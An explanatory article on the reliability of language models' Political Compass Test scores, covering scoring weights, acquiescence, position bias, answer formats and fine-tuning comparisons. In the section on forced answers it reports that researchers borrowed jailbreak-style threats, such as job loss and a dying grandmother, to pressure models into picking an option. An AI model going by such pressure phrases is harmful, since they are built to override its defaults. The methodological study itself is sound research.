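# How stable language models' answers to the Political Compass Test are, and what that means for claims about fine-tuning

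## What the Political Compass Test is and how it is given to a language model

The Political Compass Test (PCT) is an online questionnaire about political attitudes. A respondent reads 62 propositions, picks one of four answers to each, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and receives a point on a two-dimensional map. The horizontal axis runs from the economic left to the economic right, and the vertical axis runs from libertarian at the bottom to authoritarian at the top. Since the winter of 2022–23, researchers have also given the test to large language models, and many of them treat the resulting point as a measure of a model's political leaning. Some compare the points from before and after training a model on new text, and report that the training made the model more authoritarian or more extreme.

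### The questionnaire

The test's publishers, The Political Compass, say it began in 2001. They thought a single left-right scale was adequate for economics but misleading for social attitudes, so they added a social scale. One of their examples was France's National Front, which is called far right although its economic policies have at times been to the left of the French Socialist Party's. They credit the psychoanalyst Wilhelm Reich, the psychologist Hans Eysenck and the philosopher Theodor Adorno as forerunners, and advertise the test as applicable to "all democracies". The founder is Wayne Brittenden, a political journalist, and Pace News Ltd holds the copyright.

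*Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) lists all the propositions: seven on the respondent's country and the world, 14 on the economy, 18 on personal social values, 12 on wider society, five on religion and six on sex. Each is one sentence long. "The freer the market, the freer the people" is in the economic group, and "All authority should be questioned" is in the group on personal values. Others deal with spanking, astrology, abstract art and the death penalty, so the test goes well beyond ordinary party politics. There is no neutral answer, so someone who has no view on abstract art, or who thinks a proposition is badly worded, still has to agree or disagree.

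The website converts the 62 answers into two scores between −10 and +10. The economic score is negative on the left and positive on the right; the social score is negative for libertarian answers and positive for authoritarian ones. Each score is a weighted sum:

score = constant + w₁(a₁) + w₂(a₂) + … + w₆₂(a₆₂)

Here aᵢ is the answer to proposition i, and wᵢ(aᵢ) is the number of points that answer adds or subtracts. The publishers do not disclose the weights, so researchers have inferred them by submitting made-up answer sheets to the website and recording the resulting scores.

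The signs of the two scores place each respondent in one of four quadrants: libertarian-left, libertarian-right, authoritarian-left or authoritarian-right. Here "libertarian" means only the opposite of authoritarian. It doesn't also suggest free-market economics, as it does in American usage, so a person who wants to nationalise the banks can still be libertarian on this test.

Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), who rebuilt the scoring formula from such answer sheets in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, warn that the centre of the map, (0, 0), does not represent the average voter of any particular place. As far as they know, nobody has substantially revised the propositions or the weights since 2001. Issues that divided people then may not divide them now, and what counts as a moderate opinion differs from country to country. A social score of +2 means that the answers lean authoritarian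 on the test's fixed scale, but it does not show how they compare with the answers the public would give.

### One administration, step by step

The template that Röttger and colleagues used is typical. It opens with a question such as "What is your opinion on the following proposition", followed by the proposition (for example, the free-market one) and the four numbered options. It may end with a *forced-choice prompt*, an added instruction telling the model that it must pick one of the listed options.

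Most researchers include that instruction because a chat model given the options without it will often reply that, as an AI, it has no personal opinions, or will set out arguments for both sides. Either reply might serve a user well, but neither is a *valid answer*, meaning one that selects exactly one of the four PCT options, and only valid answers can be scored. With the instruction, however, the researcher no longer observes what the model does by default. Röttger and colleagues consider this a serious drawback because they see little justification for drawing conclusions about a model from a side it takes only when instructed to.

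Readers of the published scores can easily overlook other settings. The researcher may put all 62 propositions into one conversation, where the model's earlier answers can influence later ones, or start a new conversation for each. She also chooses a *temperature*, which controls how random the model's choice of words is; at zero, the model always takes the most probable continuation. Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026) give a careful recent example in *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*. They sent every proposition as a separate request with no conversation history, kept the order fixed, set the temperature to 0.5, and ran the whole questionnaire four times for each combination of model and language. The repeated runs let them see how much the score varied by chance alone. They do not interpret the scores as stable political preferences like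 a person's.

The researcher then has to turn the model's reply into one of four answers. The simplest way is to search the text for the options. Röttger and colleagues' program accepted a reply that mentioned exactly one option, such as "3) Agree", and rejected replies that began with "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". Alternatively, because a language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, a researcher with access to those probabilities can look up the probability of each of the four option labels and average the options, weighted by their probabilities.

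The two readings can differ by more than one might expect. Take an imaginary proposition whose four answers, from strong disagreement to strong agreement, are worth −0.3, −0.1, +0.1 and +0.3 points on the social axis, and a model that gives them probabilities of 0.10, 0.45, 0.40 and 0.05. At temperature zero the text is "disagree", and the proposition contributes −0.1. The average is

0.10 × (−0.3) + 0.45 × (−0.1) + 0.40 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.3 = −0.02

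which is close to nothing. Now let some training shift six percentage points from "disagree" to "agree". The text flips, and the contribution jumps by 0.2 points, whereas the average creeps up by 0.012. A model that was nearly undecided before and is nearly undecided after can thus look as if it had changed sides. Debevc and colleagues score from probabilities, in part because this keeps the luck of a single draw out of the result.

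Finally, the researcher enters the answers on the website or into a reconstruction of its formula, which requires an answer to every question. According to Röttger and colleagues, David Rozado handled missing answers in *The Political Preferences of LLMs* (2024) by repeating a prompt up to ten times until the model gave a valid answer, and by picking an answer at random if it never did. This allows a score to be calculated, but if a model declines often, part of its score is random.

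### Why researchers took it up, and what they usually find

The test appeals to researchers because its 62 short prompts cost very little to run, many readers already know the map from the internet, and the result is a single dot that can be plotted next to the dots for politicians. The test's publishers placed Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the map in 2020, for example. By February 2024, Röttger and colleagues had found 12 studies that used the test on language models.

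The earliest of these is *The political ideology of conversational AI*, by Hartmann, Schwenzow and Witte (2023). They questioned ChatGPT within weeks of its release in November 2022. Much of their paper concerns voting advice applications, which are websites that match voters to parties before an election. ChatGPT's answers on a German and a Dutch application were closest to those of the Greens. To test whether this result held beyond the parties of two countries, Hartmann and colleagues used the PCT, because it is "nation-agnostic" and known worldwide. Their forced-choice prompt told ChatGPT that it could only answer with one of the four labels. ChatGPT agreed that possessing marijuana for personal use should not be a crime, and disagreed that the rich pay too much tax. Its overall result was in the libertarian-left quadrant, at about (−7, −5) as Röttger and colleagues read the chart.

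Hartmann and colleagues checked whether the result depended on the prompt by running the test five more times: once unchanged, once with the propositions in reverse order, once with polite phrases added, once with every proposition negated, and once in Spanish. The dot stayed in the same quadrant each time, but Röttger and colleagues note that it was substantially nearer to the centre on the negated version. A respondent who attends only to content should disagree with the negation of any proposition they agreed with, and so end up in roughly the same place. The shift may come from *acquiescence*, a tendency to agree with statements regardless of content, or from negated sentences being harder to parse. One run per variant is too few to tell what caused it.

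Later work has mostly put models in the same quadrant. In *PRISM*, Azzopardi and Moshfeghi (2024) audited 21 models from seven providers and found most of them economically left and socially liberal. Debevc and colleagues tested eight models from Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 families, sampling 300 set-ups that varied the instructions, the order of the options, the language and more. Averaged over the set-ups, most of the models still leaned libertarian-left, though their exact coordinates shifted considerably with the phrasing of the instructions, the language and the answer format. The quadrant is therefore a fairly solid finding for the models tested, but a coarse one, since a model's score could move from (−9, −9) to (−1, −1) without leaving it.

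### Reliability, validity and the effect of further training

The test must meet a higher standard to support a claim about such a shift than to support a claim about a quadrant. *Reliability* is whether a measurement repeats. A kitchen scale is reliable if it shows the same weight for the same bag of flour on Monday and Tuesday. *Validity* is whether a measurement captures what people say it captures. The length of a child's foot is easy to measure reliably, and it rises with reading skill because older children have bigger feet and read better, but it isn't a valid measure of reading skill.

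Rozado acknowledges that political questionnaires vary on both counts. He gave 11 different tests to 24 chat models because critics can dispute the validity of any single test. This helps only as far as the other tests are sound. Röttger and colleagues point out that one of the alternatives used by Rozado and several others comes from a website that also has a quiz about which Greek god the visitor resembles, though they concede that the PCT itself has been criticized for bias and a thin theoretical basis.

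A more direct check is to measure the same thing in two ways and see whether the results agree. Azzopardi and Moshfeghi did this with the PCT. They asked each model to rate the propositions directly, and separately had it write an essay on each one, after which a second language model rated how far the essay agreed with the proposition. Across the models, the economic scores from the two methods correlated at 0.83. The social scores correlated at only 0.56, which means that one set accounts for about a third of the variation in the other. Azzopardi and Moshfeghi attribute the discrepancy to refusals and neutral answers, which were more common under direct questioning. On average, models refused 13% of the time when asked for a rating and 1% of the time when asked for an essay. That explanation may well be right, but the choice of method still matters more on the social axis, which is the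 one that any claim about authoritarianism depends on.

*Fine-tuning* is the further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset. A clinic might train a general chat model on a few thousand of its own appointment letters so that the model drafts new ones in the clinic's style. This training adjusts the same internal numbers that produce all the model's other text, so its answers to political propositions can change even if no letter mentions politics. The model before fine-tuning is called the *starting model*, and the usual experiment gives the PCT to both the starting model and the fine-tuned one.

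If a model scores −4 on the social axis before fine-tuning and −1 after, the shift could have several causes. The fine-tuned model may now favour obedience and punishment across a wide range of text, which is what most readers will take "more authoritarian" to mean. But it may only have become more likely to agree with any statement, or to choose the first option listed. It may have stopped declining to answer, in which case the second score includes propositions that were missing from the first. Or the starting model's own score might vary by three points if the researcher reworded the opening question a few times. The two scores are not enough to distinguish these explanations. The researcher would have to return to the 62 answers behind each score and measure how much they change for reasons other than the politics of the training text.

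## What the scoring rule does with answers that ignore the question

A model's position on the map can come from its answers to the propositions, or partly from guessing, agreeing with everything or picking whichever option comes first. Debevc and colleagues rebuilt the scoring formula, which gives the value of each answer and so can be used to work out how far these habits can move a score.

### Recovering the weights

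They generated 372 random answer sheets, submitted each one to the site, and looked for the weighted sum of the answers that best reproduced the returned scores. With enough different answer sheets, only one set of weights fits the scores.

A few hundred sheets are enough because the rule has only 187 unknowns for each axis. There are 62 × 4 = 248 possible answers, but every sheet contains exactly one answer to each proposition. Adding a point to all four answers to a proposition and subtracting a point from the constant would therefore change no score. So the totals determine only the differences in value between the four answers, which leaves three unknowns per proposition, plus the constant.

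Debevc and colleagues fitted the formula on 322 answer sheets and used it to predict the scores of the other 50. The typical error was 0.0034 points on the economic axis and 0.0033 on the social axis, each of which is 20 points wide. The fitted formula only approximates the test's own, which is unpublished, but an error that small can't affect any claim about a model's politics.

| | Economic axis | Social axis |
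|---|---|---|
| Propositions that count | 18 | 43 |
| Average distance between the two extreme answers, in points | 1.11 | 0.47 |
| Smallest and largest such distance | 0.75 and 1.38 | 0.36 and 0.57 |
| Split by the direction in which agreement moves the score | 9 and 9 | 31 and 12 |
| Variance of the score when every answer is a guess | 3.91 | 1.54 |

Every proposition counts on exactly one axis except the claim that a genuine free market requires limits on the power of predatory multinationals to create monopolies, which counts on neither. Debevc and colleagues checked this by hand, and the site returned the same scores whichever of the four answers they gave.

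Other researchers' counts differ slightly. Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, used an existing reconstruction and counted 17 economic and 45 social propositions. The gap disappears if one moves a single proposition from the social to the economic side and drops the one that counts for nothing. Levy Yeyati and colleagues, who took their weights from a 2024 paper by Motoki and colleagues, also arrive at 18, 43 and one, and their formula has the same constants as that of Gurgurov and colleagues:

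economic score = (sum of economic points) / 8 + 0.38

social score = (sum of social points) / 19.5 + 2.41

So the disagreement is probably about how to count the propositions, and the underlying rule looks the same.

The 2.41 apparently doesn't build an authoritarian tilt into the test. Debevc and colleagues find that random answers average zero, which is possible only if the points for those answers add up to about −47 on average before the division. The constant then just moves the average back to the centre.

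The table also shows that a single economic answer moves the score more than twice as much as a single social one, because only 18 propositions cover the 20-point economic axis. Switching five economic answers from one extreme to the other moves the score by about 5.5 points, compared with about 2.4 for five social answers.

### Guessing

A respondent who picks each of the four options with equal probability will score (0, 0) on average, the exact centre of the map, but any one run can land some way off. The variances of 3.91 and 1.54 correspond to standard deviations of about 2.0 points on the economic axis and 1.2 on the social axis. Because each score is the sum of many small independent contributions, roughly two runs in three will fall within one standard deviation of zero on each axis, and about one in twenty will fall outside two.

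A before-and-after comparison includes the random variation of two runs. If a model guessed every answer both before and after training, the difference between its scores would have a standard deviation of about 2.8 points on the economic axis and 1.75 on the social axis. The model would therefore seem to have moved by more than 1.75 points on the social axis about a third of the time. No capable model guesses every answer, but when a model is unsure of many of them, a modest shift between two single runs can mean little.

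### Giving the same answer to everything

Random guessing doesn't push the score in either direction on average, but giving the same answer to every proposition can, depending on how the propositions are worded. Agreement moves the economic score to the right on nine propositions and to the left on the other nine, so a respondent who strongly agrees with all 18 ends up close to zero. On the social propositions, agreement moves the score one way on 31 and the other way on only 12. The difference of 19 propositions, at about 0.235 points each, moves the same respondent's social score by roughly 4.5 points.

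Debevc and colleagues report almost exactly that size. They say a model that always picks the first option in the standard order, "strongly disagree", scores about (0.0, +4.36), which they call a substantial authoritarian bias produced entirely by the format. They attribute it to the larger number of social propositions, but 43 evenly balanced propositions would cancel just as well as 18 do, so the cause must be the imbalance in wording.

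The positive sign is harder to accept. For blanket disagreement to score +4.36, disagreeing would have to be the authoritarian answer on most social propositions, and other results in the same paper suggest the opposite. Rejecting the claim that one's race is superior counts as libertarian, and so does rejecting "an eye for an eye". When one of the paper's prompts told models to accept the premise of each statement without applying a safety filter, they agreed more with several propositions, including one on the efficiency of a one-party state, and their social scores rose.

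*Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) is consistent with this reading. It reports that agreeing is the right-wing answer to more of the test's propositions than it is the left-wing answer, so someone inclined to agree drifts rightward, by about 0.26 on the paper's normalised scale. If the economic propositions split evenly, the imbalance must come from the social ones.

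Strongly disagreeing with all 62 propositions probably scores about −4.4 on the social axis, and strongly agreeing with all 62 about +4.4, which would make the published sign an error. Submitting two more answer sheets to the website would show whether this is right.

The direction matters because people have found that models favour some options over others. *AuAu* (2026), a benchmark for authoritarian leanings in language models, cites evidence that models can favour the answer listed last or lean towards agreement. On the usual PCT layout the last answer is "strongly agree", so both habits would make a model look more authoritarian. A preference for the first answer would make it look more libertarian.

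### A constructed example

Most models start out in the libertarian-left quadrant, so consider an imaginary one that scores −5 on the social axis. Some fine-tuning on harmless text makes it less attentive. It now ignores the content of 30% of the propositions and answers the other 70% exactly as before. Assume also that the affected propositions are a random sample of the social ones. The expected score is then

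new score = 0.7 × (−5) + 0.3 × c

where c is the score the model would get if it used its new habit on the whole test. The unaffected answers always contribute −3.5, and the habit supplies the rest.

| What the model does on the affected 30% | c | Expected social score |
|---|---|---|
| Answers as before | −5 | −5.0 |
| Guesses | 0 | −3.5 |
| Always answers "strongly agree" | +4.36 | −2.2 |
| Always answers "strongly disagree" | −4.36 | −4.8 |

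The last two rows assume that agreement moves the score in the authoritarian direction. If the sign that Debevc and colleagues published is correct after all, the two rows swap scores, and the habit of picking the first option brings the score to −2.2.

Guessing moves this model's score 1.5 points towards the authoritarian end, and blanket agreement moves it 2.8 points, even though the model's answers are unchanged on every proposition whose content it still takes into account. Someone who saw only the scores from before and after fine-tuning could easily report that it had made the model more authoritarian. Guessing always pulls scores towards the centre, so a model that started at +5 and began to guess would fall to +3.5 and seem to have become more libertarian. Since so many models start on the libertarian left, almost anything that makes them answer less carefully will move their scores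 to the right and towards authority.

The economic score offers a partial check. Suppose the model also started at −5 on that axis. Guessing on 30% of the economic propositions would bring it to −3.5. Agreeing with that 30% regardless of content would do the same, because agreements on the economic axis cancel out. Guessing would therefore be expected to shrink both scores equally, while a much larger movement on the social axis would fit a habit of agreeing. That larger movement would also fit a real change in what the model says about authority, so the comparison can make one explanation more plausible but can't rule out the other.

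The false shift of 1.5 points depends heavily on the assumption that the model guesses on a random sample of propositions. Thirty per cent of the 43 propositions is about 13. If the model's earlier answers to those 13 had cancelled out, guessing on them would leave the expected score at −5. If it had given the most libertarian answer to every one, they would have contributed about −3.1 points, and guessing would move the expected score to about −1.9. Real models may well start guessing first on the propositions where their answers were least firm, in which case the false shift would be smaller than 1.5. Even with a random sample, these figures are averages over many runs, and in a single run the guesses on 13 propositions alone have a standard deviation of about 0.7 points.

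### Averaging over four orderings

Debevc and colleagues deal with some of these habits by showing the options in four arrangements and averaging the results. The arrangements reverse the order of the answers, the order of the numbers or letters attached to them, both, or neither. The table shows what three respondents, each with one fixed habit, would choose under each arrangement.

| Options as shown, from top to bottom | Always picks the top option | Always picks number 1 | Always agrees strongly |
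|---|---|---|---|
| 1 strongly disagree … 4 strongly agree | strongly disagree | strongly disagree | strongly agree |
| 1 strongly agree … 4 strongly disagree | strongly agree | strongly agree | strongly agree |
| 4 strongly disagree … 1 strongly agree | strongly disagree | strongly agree | strongly agree |
| 4 strongly agree … 1 strongly disagree | strongly agree | strongly disagree | strongly agree |

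The respondent who always picks the top option has a *position bias*, a tendency to choose an option because of its place in the list. The one who always picks number 1 has a *label bias*, a tendency to choose an option because of its letter or number. Each strongly disagrees in two arrangements and strongly agrees in the other two, so both average out at the centre of the map. The first two arrangements would be enough for that, but adding the other two means that number 1 is not always at the top, so a researcher can see which bias the model has.

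The third respondent still has a social score of about +4.4 after averaging. Acquiescence is a response to the statement, or at least to the fact that somebody has asserted it, so the order of the options doesn't affect it. Debevc and colleagues acknowledge that a model can still move towards an edge of the map if it always picks the same answer by its meaning.

The prompt that told models to accept each premise shows how large this effect can get. Debevc and colleagues used it in English-language chats, where the model first wrote a reply and then chose an option, and tested 12 combinations of model and reasoning mode. The prompt raised social scores in all 12, by between 0.59 and 3.12 points, while economic scores changed much less, by between −0.01 and +0.81. This pattern would be expected if models simply agreed more, because agreement raises the score on 31 social propositions and lowers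 it on 12, while the economic propositions are split nine to nine. The prompt also mentioned a safety filter, which might specifically have made models less reluctant to endorse offensive claims. But agreement with the proposition on astrology, which is not a safety topic, also rose in all 12, by an average of 1.2 steps on the four-step scale.

Reversing the options cancels position bias, but to cancel acquiescence one would have to reverse the propositions, as Hartmann and colleagues did in one of their runs. However, negation can make answers ambiguous. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that after a negative question such as "don't you agree", it isn't always clear whether "yes" means agreement.

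Counting how often a model agrees is a poor way to tell whether it is ignoring the questions. Gurgurov and colleagues used this count to check that their seven models were not repeating one answer, and found that all of them disagreed slightly more often than they agreed. On the likely reading of the weights, a perfectly consistent libertarian-left respondent would disagree with 40 of the 61 propositions that count, so a surplus of disagreement can come from libertarian answers or from a habit of saying no. The 12 social propositions on which agreement is libertarian are the ones that distinguish the two, because a libertarian would agree with them and a respondent who habitually says no would not.

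Even for position bias, averaging over orderings removes the false direction but still leaves the score too close to the centre. Suppose the imaginary model at −5 picks the top option, whatever it says, on 30% of the propositions. Across the four arrangements, the pushes in either direction cancel, so those propositions contribute nothing on average and the score comes out at −3.5, as if the model had guessed on them.

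### What a score near the centre means

A model with centrist views scores about (0, 0), but so does one that guesses. A model that favors answers by their position or label also gets this score once its results are averaged across the orderings. Strong views in opposite directions can also cancel out. The score alone can't distinguish these cases, so Debevc and colleagues went back to the individual answers.

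For each proposition, they took the model's most probable answer. They then computed the share of answers at either extreme ("strongly agree" or "strongly disagree") and the share that pointed in a chosen direction, which was libertarian-left for a model with no special instructions. Two of the four possible answers to every proposition are extreme, and two point in the chosen direction, so a model that guesses will score 50% on both measures.

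The social axis has 31 propositions worded in one direction and 12 in the other. This imbalance could have distorted the second measure, because a model that gave the same answer to every proposition would reach 72% (31 of 43) if that answer suited the larger group. Debevc and colleagues therefore calculated the share separately for each group and averaged the two. A constant answer then gets 100% in one group and 0% in the other, which averages to 50%.

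The smallest model tested, Google's Gemma 3 with one billion parameters, sat close to the centre of the map, and its answers pointed in the libertarian-left direction exactly half the time on both axes. Yet nearly four-fifths of its answers were at the extremes, well above the 50% expected from random guessing, so the model probably tended to choose from one end of the list or one end of the numbering.

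In a single run without instructions, a person with strong but mixed opinions, such as someone permissive about sex and severe about crime, would produce the same two figures. But Debevc and colleagues also told the model to answer as a centrist and as a supporter of each of the four quadrants, and in every case the share of answers pointing towards the assigned position stayed at about 50%. A respondent with real but mixed opinions who understood the request should have moved at least a little. The better explanation is that the content of the propositions had almost no influence on which answers this model chose.

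When told to answer as a centrist, the largest Gemma 3 model, with 27 billion parameters, instead kept mostly the same opinions and expressed them more mildly, which also moves a score toward the center. Without instructions, about 70% of its answers on each axis pointed libertarian-left, and around 60% were extreme. With the centrist instruction, the share of extreme answers fell to 21% on the economic axis and 26% on the social axis, but the share pointing libertarian-left barely changed, at 64% and 71%.

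The same two shares would help explain why a fine-tuned model's score has moved from −5 towards zero. If its answers have become milder but still point the same way, it has softened its tone. If they are as extreme as before but now point each way about equally often, it has probably stopped responding to the propositions. If its position has really changed, its answers should consistently point the other way on particular subjects, even when the options are reversed.

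## Experiments on the answer format: forced, unforced and open-ended

The calculations so far assume that a model picks one of the four options, but many models do so only when the prompt forces them to. Researchers choose whether to force an answer, and this choice affects both which models get a score and what the score is.

Röttger and colleagues first reviewed whether the 12 earlier PCT studies had forced models to choose an option. Ten used prompts meant to make the model choose exactly one. The other two, by Feng and colleagues and by Thapa and colleagues (both 2023), let text-generating models reply freely and used a classifier to sort the replies into agreement and disagreement. Ghafouri and colleagues (2023), who were among the ten, thought their prompt not only produced answers they could score but also gave the model "the freedom to manifest its inherent biases".

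Only three of the 12 articles tested whether changing the prompt, rather than just repeating it, would change the result. Hartmann and colleagues ran their five variants. Motoki and colleagues shuffled the order of the propositions 100 times and found substantial variation. Feng and colleagues tried six paraphrases and found stable results for some models but not others. Röttger and colleagues concluded that nobody had conclusively shown the scores to be robust to changes in the prompt.

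All 12 articles cover some version of GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT, and only five cover any other model. Two take their PCT results from the same third article. Eight don't report the settings that control randomness, and Röttger and colleagues think six of those probably ran each prompt only once, at a setting where the reply varies by chance. So the early agreement that ChatGPT was libertarian-left came largely from people asking one model the same kind of question in the same format.

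### Leaving out the instruction to choose

An *unforced answer* is what a model gives when it sees the options but nobody tells it to pick one. In January 2024 Röttger and colleagues collected unforced answers to all 62 propositions from ten models at temperature zero. They then added four forcing instructions of increasing strength. The first told the model to answer only with the label. The second added that it had to pick one of the four options. The third added that otherwise "I will lose my job", and the fourth added that the user's grandmother would die as well. They borrowed the threats from jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's safety training.

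| Model | Valid answers without a forcing instruction | Effect of the forcing instructions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (two versions) | None | Few or no valid answers with any of them |
| GPT-3.5 (two versions) | None and 1 of 62 | At least 80.6% valid; the older version complied more as the force increased |
| Zephyr 7b | None | Worked best at the mildest level |
| Llama 2 (7b, 13b, 70b) | From 6.5% (7b) to 45.2% (13b) | Complied with the plain instructions, stopped complying with the threats |
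| Mistral 7b v0.2 | 71.0% | Worked best at the mildest level |
| Mistral 7b v0.1 | 75.8% | 100% valid with all of them |

When models were not forced to choose an option, even the most compliant one gave an invalid answer to about a quarter of the propositions, and five of the ten models gave at most one valid answer.

Few of these invalid answers were refusals. Röttger and colleagues labelled 100 of them by hand, ten from each model. In 95, the model emphasised that it could not express an opinion, but 63 went on to present arguments for both sides, 22 argued for one side, and six refused to answer. The number of refusals is approximate because the two annotators disagreed on 18 answers, mostly over whether they counted as refusals.

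The table shows how often models chose an option but not which one they chose, so it can't be used to judge whether a threat makes a model more left-wing than a plain request does. It does show that the wording of the instruction determines which models a researcher can score. With the job-loss wording, a researcher would have had a nearly complete questionnaire from GPT-3.5 but would have struggled to score Llama 2. Picking the most effective wording for each model would solve that problem, but the models would then have answered different prompts.

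Fine-tuning can create the same difficulty in comparing two versions of a model, so each version's share of valid answers before any forcing is worth reporting alongside its scores.

### Writing instead of choosing

An *open-ended answer* is free text that a model writes without seeing any options, and that a person or a program then classifies as agreeing, disagreeing or neither. For this test, Röttger and colleagues wrote ten templates that asked the model, for example, to write a post for a personal blog or to answer a reporter in the street. Each template also told the model to take a clear stance by agreeing or disagreeing.

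Röttger and colleagues used the two models that had given the most complete sets of valid answers, the newer GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7b v0.1. A version of GPT-4 classified the texts these models wrote. To check its classifications, two of the researchers labelled 200 texts, and GPT-4 matched their labels on 99% of Mistral's texts and all of GPT-3.5's.

For each proposition, they then compared the majority answer over ten versions of the multiple-choice prompt with the majority over the ten writing tasks. GPT-3.5 went from agreeing in the multiple-choice format to disagreeing in the writing tasks on 19 of the 62 propositions, and Mistral on 23. Neither model went from disagreeing to agreeing on any. If the two formats were just noisy readings of the same opinion, there should have been at least a few changes in each direction. All 42 went the same way, which suggests that the format itself pushes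 the answers in one direction.

| | GPT-3.5 | Mistral 7b v0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Propositions that flipped from agree to disagree | 19 | 23 |
| Flips on the social axis: libertarian / authoritarian | 11 / 2 | 9 / 4 |
| Flips on the economic axis: right / left | 4 / 2 | 7 / 3 |
| Rough change in the social score | −1.4 to −4.2 | −0.8 to −2.4 |
| Rough change in the economic score | +0.7 to +2.2 | +1.5 to +4.4 |

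Röttger and colleagues report that 84.6% and 69.2% of the social changes were towards libertarian, and 66.6% and 70.0% of the economic ones were towards the right. The counts in the table are the whole numbers that fit those percentages and add up to 19 and 23. The last two rows are estimates based on the average weights that Debevc and colleagues recovered. The smaller figures assume that every flip went from "agree" to "disagree", which is one of the three equal steps between the extremes, and the larger figures assume that every flip went from one extreme to the other. Even the smaller figures are big enough to matter when interpreting a shift of a point or two after fine-tuning.

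Of the two models' 26 flips on social propositions, 20 (77%) were in the libertarian direction, but this may have little to do with authority. On the more likely reading of the test's weights, disagreeing is the libertarian answer to 31 of the 43 social propositions (72%), so a model that had merely become more inclined to disagree would have produced about the same result.

These flips are another reason to suspect the sign that Debevc and colleagues published, under which disagreeing with everything scores as authoritarian. Under that sign, disagreement would be libertarian on just 12 social propositions, and GPT-3.5's 11 libertarian flips would have to cover all but one of them. That is possible, since only 13 social propositions flipped for each model, but it would be quite a coincidence.

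It is harder to say which of the two formats distorts the answers. A model may agree out of habit in multiple choice, but the writing tasks seem to push it towards disagreement. Of the 200 hand-labelled texts, 79% expressed disagreement with their proposition, whereas a perfectly consistent libertarian-left respondent would disagree with about 66% of the propositions that count. The prompts also differed in more than format, since the multiple-choice prompts included the threat about losing a job and the writing tasks put the model in the position of a person with a blog or a telephone.

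The models' answers also sometimes differed between the ten writing tasks. GPT-3.5 gave conflicting answers on 13 propositions, agreeing in at least one task and disagreeing in another, and Mistral did so on ten. These answers were somewhat more stable than the models' multiple-choice answers when the question was reworded, though Röttger and colleagues note that a general tendency to disagree could explain the difference.

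Wright, Arora and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Tropes*, made the same comparison on a larger scale, with 156,240 answers to the PCT from six open models. Their prompts combined 21 descriptions of the respondent with 20 instructions, some of which listed the answer options while others left the format open. Llama 3 agreed with many propositions when the prompt listed the options, but in free text it disagreed, refused or stayed neutral more often. Röttger and colleagues had found the same pattern in other models. A small Mistral model classified the free-text answers, and its labels matched human labels 87% of the time, so roughly one in eight is wrong. These errors should affect the general pattern less than the result for any single proposition.

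### Reading an answer from probabilities

Researchers can avoid evasive replies by reading the probabilities of the option labels instead of having the model write a reply. Some take the label most likely to be the next *token* (a word or piece of a word) as the answer. In their main method, Debevc and colleagues rescale the probabilities of the four labels so that they add up to one, then average over the labels.

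Rescaling forces a choice more firmly than any threat in the prompt. Suppose a model would start its reply with "As an AI" 96% of the time, and gives 2.4% to the label for "disagree" and 1.6% to the label for "agree". After rescaling, the model appears to favour disagreement by 60% to 40%. The score doesn't show that the model would almost never have chosen an option.

In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) measured how often a model's most probable option label differs from the answer in its full written reply. They gave six chat models 414 opinion questions from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, and asked each question ten times with the options shuffled. They used a classifier with 99% accuracy to identify the answer in each written reply. The label and the written answer differed up to 66.2% of the time for the smallest Llama 2 model, but the figure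 was 13.3% for the largest. They generally differed less often for the Mistral models than for the Llama 2 models.

Refusals explain a large part of the mismatch between first-token probabilities and written answers, since the smallest Llama 2 model declined about half the questions, but a considerable part remains when refusals are excluded. One cause was the sample answer in the prompt. When the prompt included a sample question with the answer "C", the largest Llama 2 model gave its highest first-token probability to "C" about 85% of the time, compared with 32.1% when the prompt told it to begin with a single letter. Its written answers were spread more evenly.

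There is some reason to trust the written answers more than the first token. On exam questions with known answers, the smallest Llama 2 model scored 41.0% when graded on its written answers and 34.9% when graded on its first token. For five of the six models, the written opinions were also more consistent when the options were reordered. *Look at the Text* (2024), by several of the same researchers, likewise found written answers more robust where they disagreed with the first-token answers, and strongly cautioned against relying on first-token probabilities alone.

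All of these models are old, and the mismatch shrank as Llama 2 models got larger, so the figures shouldn't be applied to current systems. The mismatch is still worth checking for, because fine-tuning could teach a model to begin its replies differently, which would change the first-token probabilities without changing the opinions in the rest of the text.

### Writing first and choosing afterwards

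Debevc and colleagues combined the two formats in their English-language chats. The model first wrote a reply, then the researchers appended a short phrase such as "Final answer key:" and read the probabilities of the four labels at that point. The model could thus explain or qualify its answer before it had to choose an option, and it classified its own reply.

They ran the Gemma 3 models in ordinary chat and the Qwen 3 models both with reasoning before the reply ("think" mode) and without it ("no-think" mode). The table gives the average shifts; negative numbers mean more left-wing or more libertarian.

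| Comparison | Economic score | Social score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat instead of direct choice | −0.65 | −0.72 |
| Chat with reasoning instead of direct choice | −1.91 | −1.54 |
| Reasoning on instead of off, Qwen 3 only | −0.33 | −0.20 |

The first two rows come from a small sample, because only 12 prompts per model matched exactly between the chat and direct designs. The shifts for ordinary chat are only suggestive, since their uncertainty intervals included zero once Debevc and colleagues allowed for differences between models. The larger shifts for chat with reasoning are better supported.

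The third row is based on many more matched prompts, including some that assigned the model a political role. Its economic shift is clear (the interval runs from −0.56 to −0.18), but its social shift is not, and one of the four Qwen models moved in the authoritarian direction. If switching on reasoning moves the economic score by only about a third of a point, most of the 1.91 points in the second row probably came from something else, such as writing an answer first or the particular 12 prompts used.

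The results were also less sensitive to the prompt in reasoning mode. The spread of the social scores across prompts was smaller in all 24 combinations of Qwen model and assigned role, typically by a little under half. The economic position also moved, so reasoning mode did not simply measure the same position more precisely. Debevc and colleagues attribute the difference between the two modes to the whole set-up and not to reasoning alone, because the modes also differed in temperature, in the rule for sampling words and in the permitted length.

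A model might misclassify its own reply. Where the reply contained an explicit final verdict and both stages were unambiguous, the option the model chose matched that verdict 95.0% of the time. The rate was 75.3% for the smallest Gemma model and 88.0% for the next smallest. Misclassification is unlikely to explain much of the shift in larger models.

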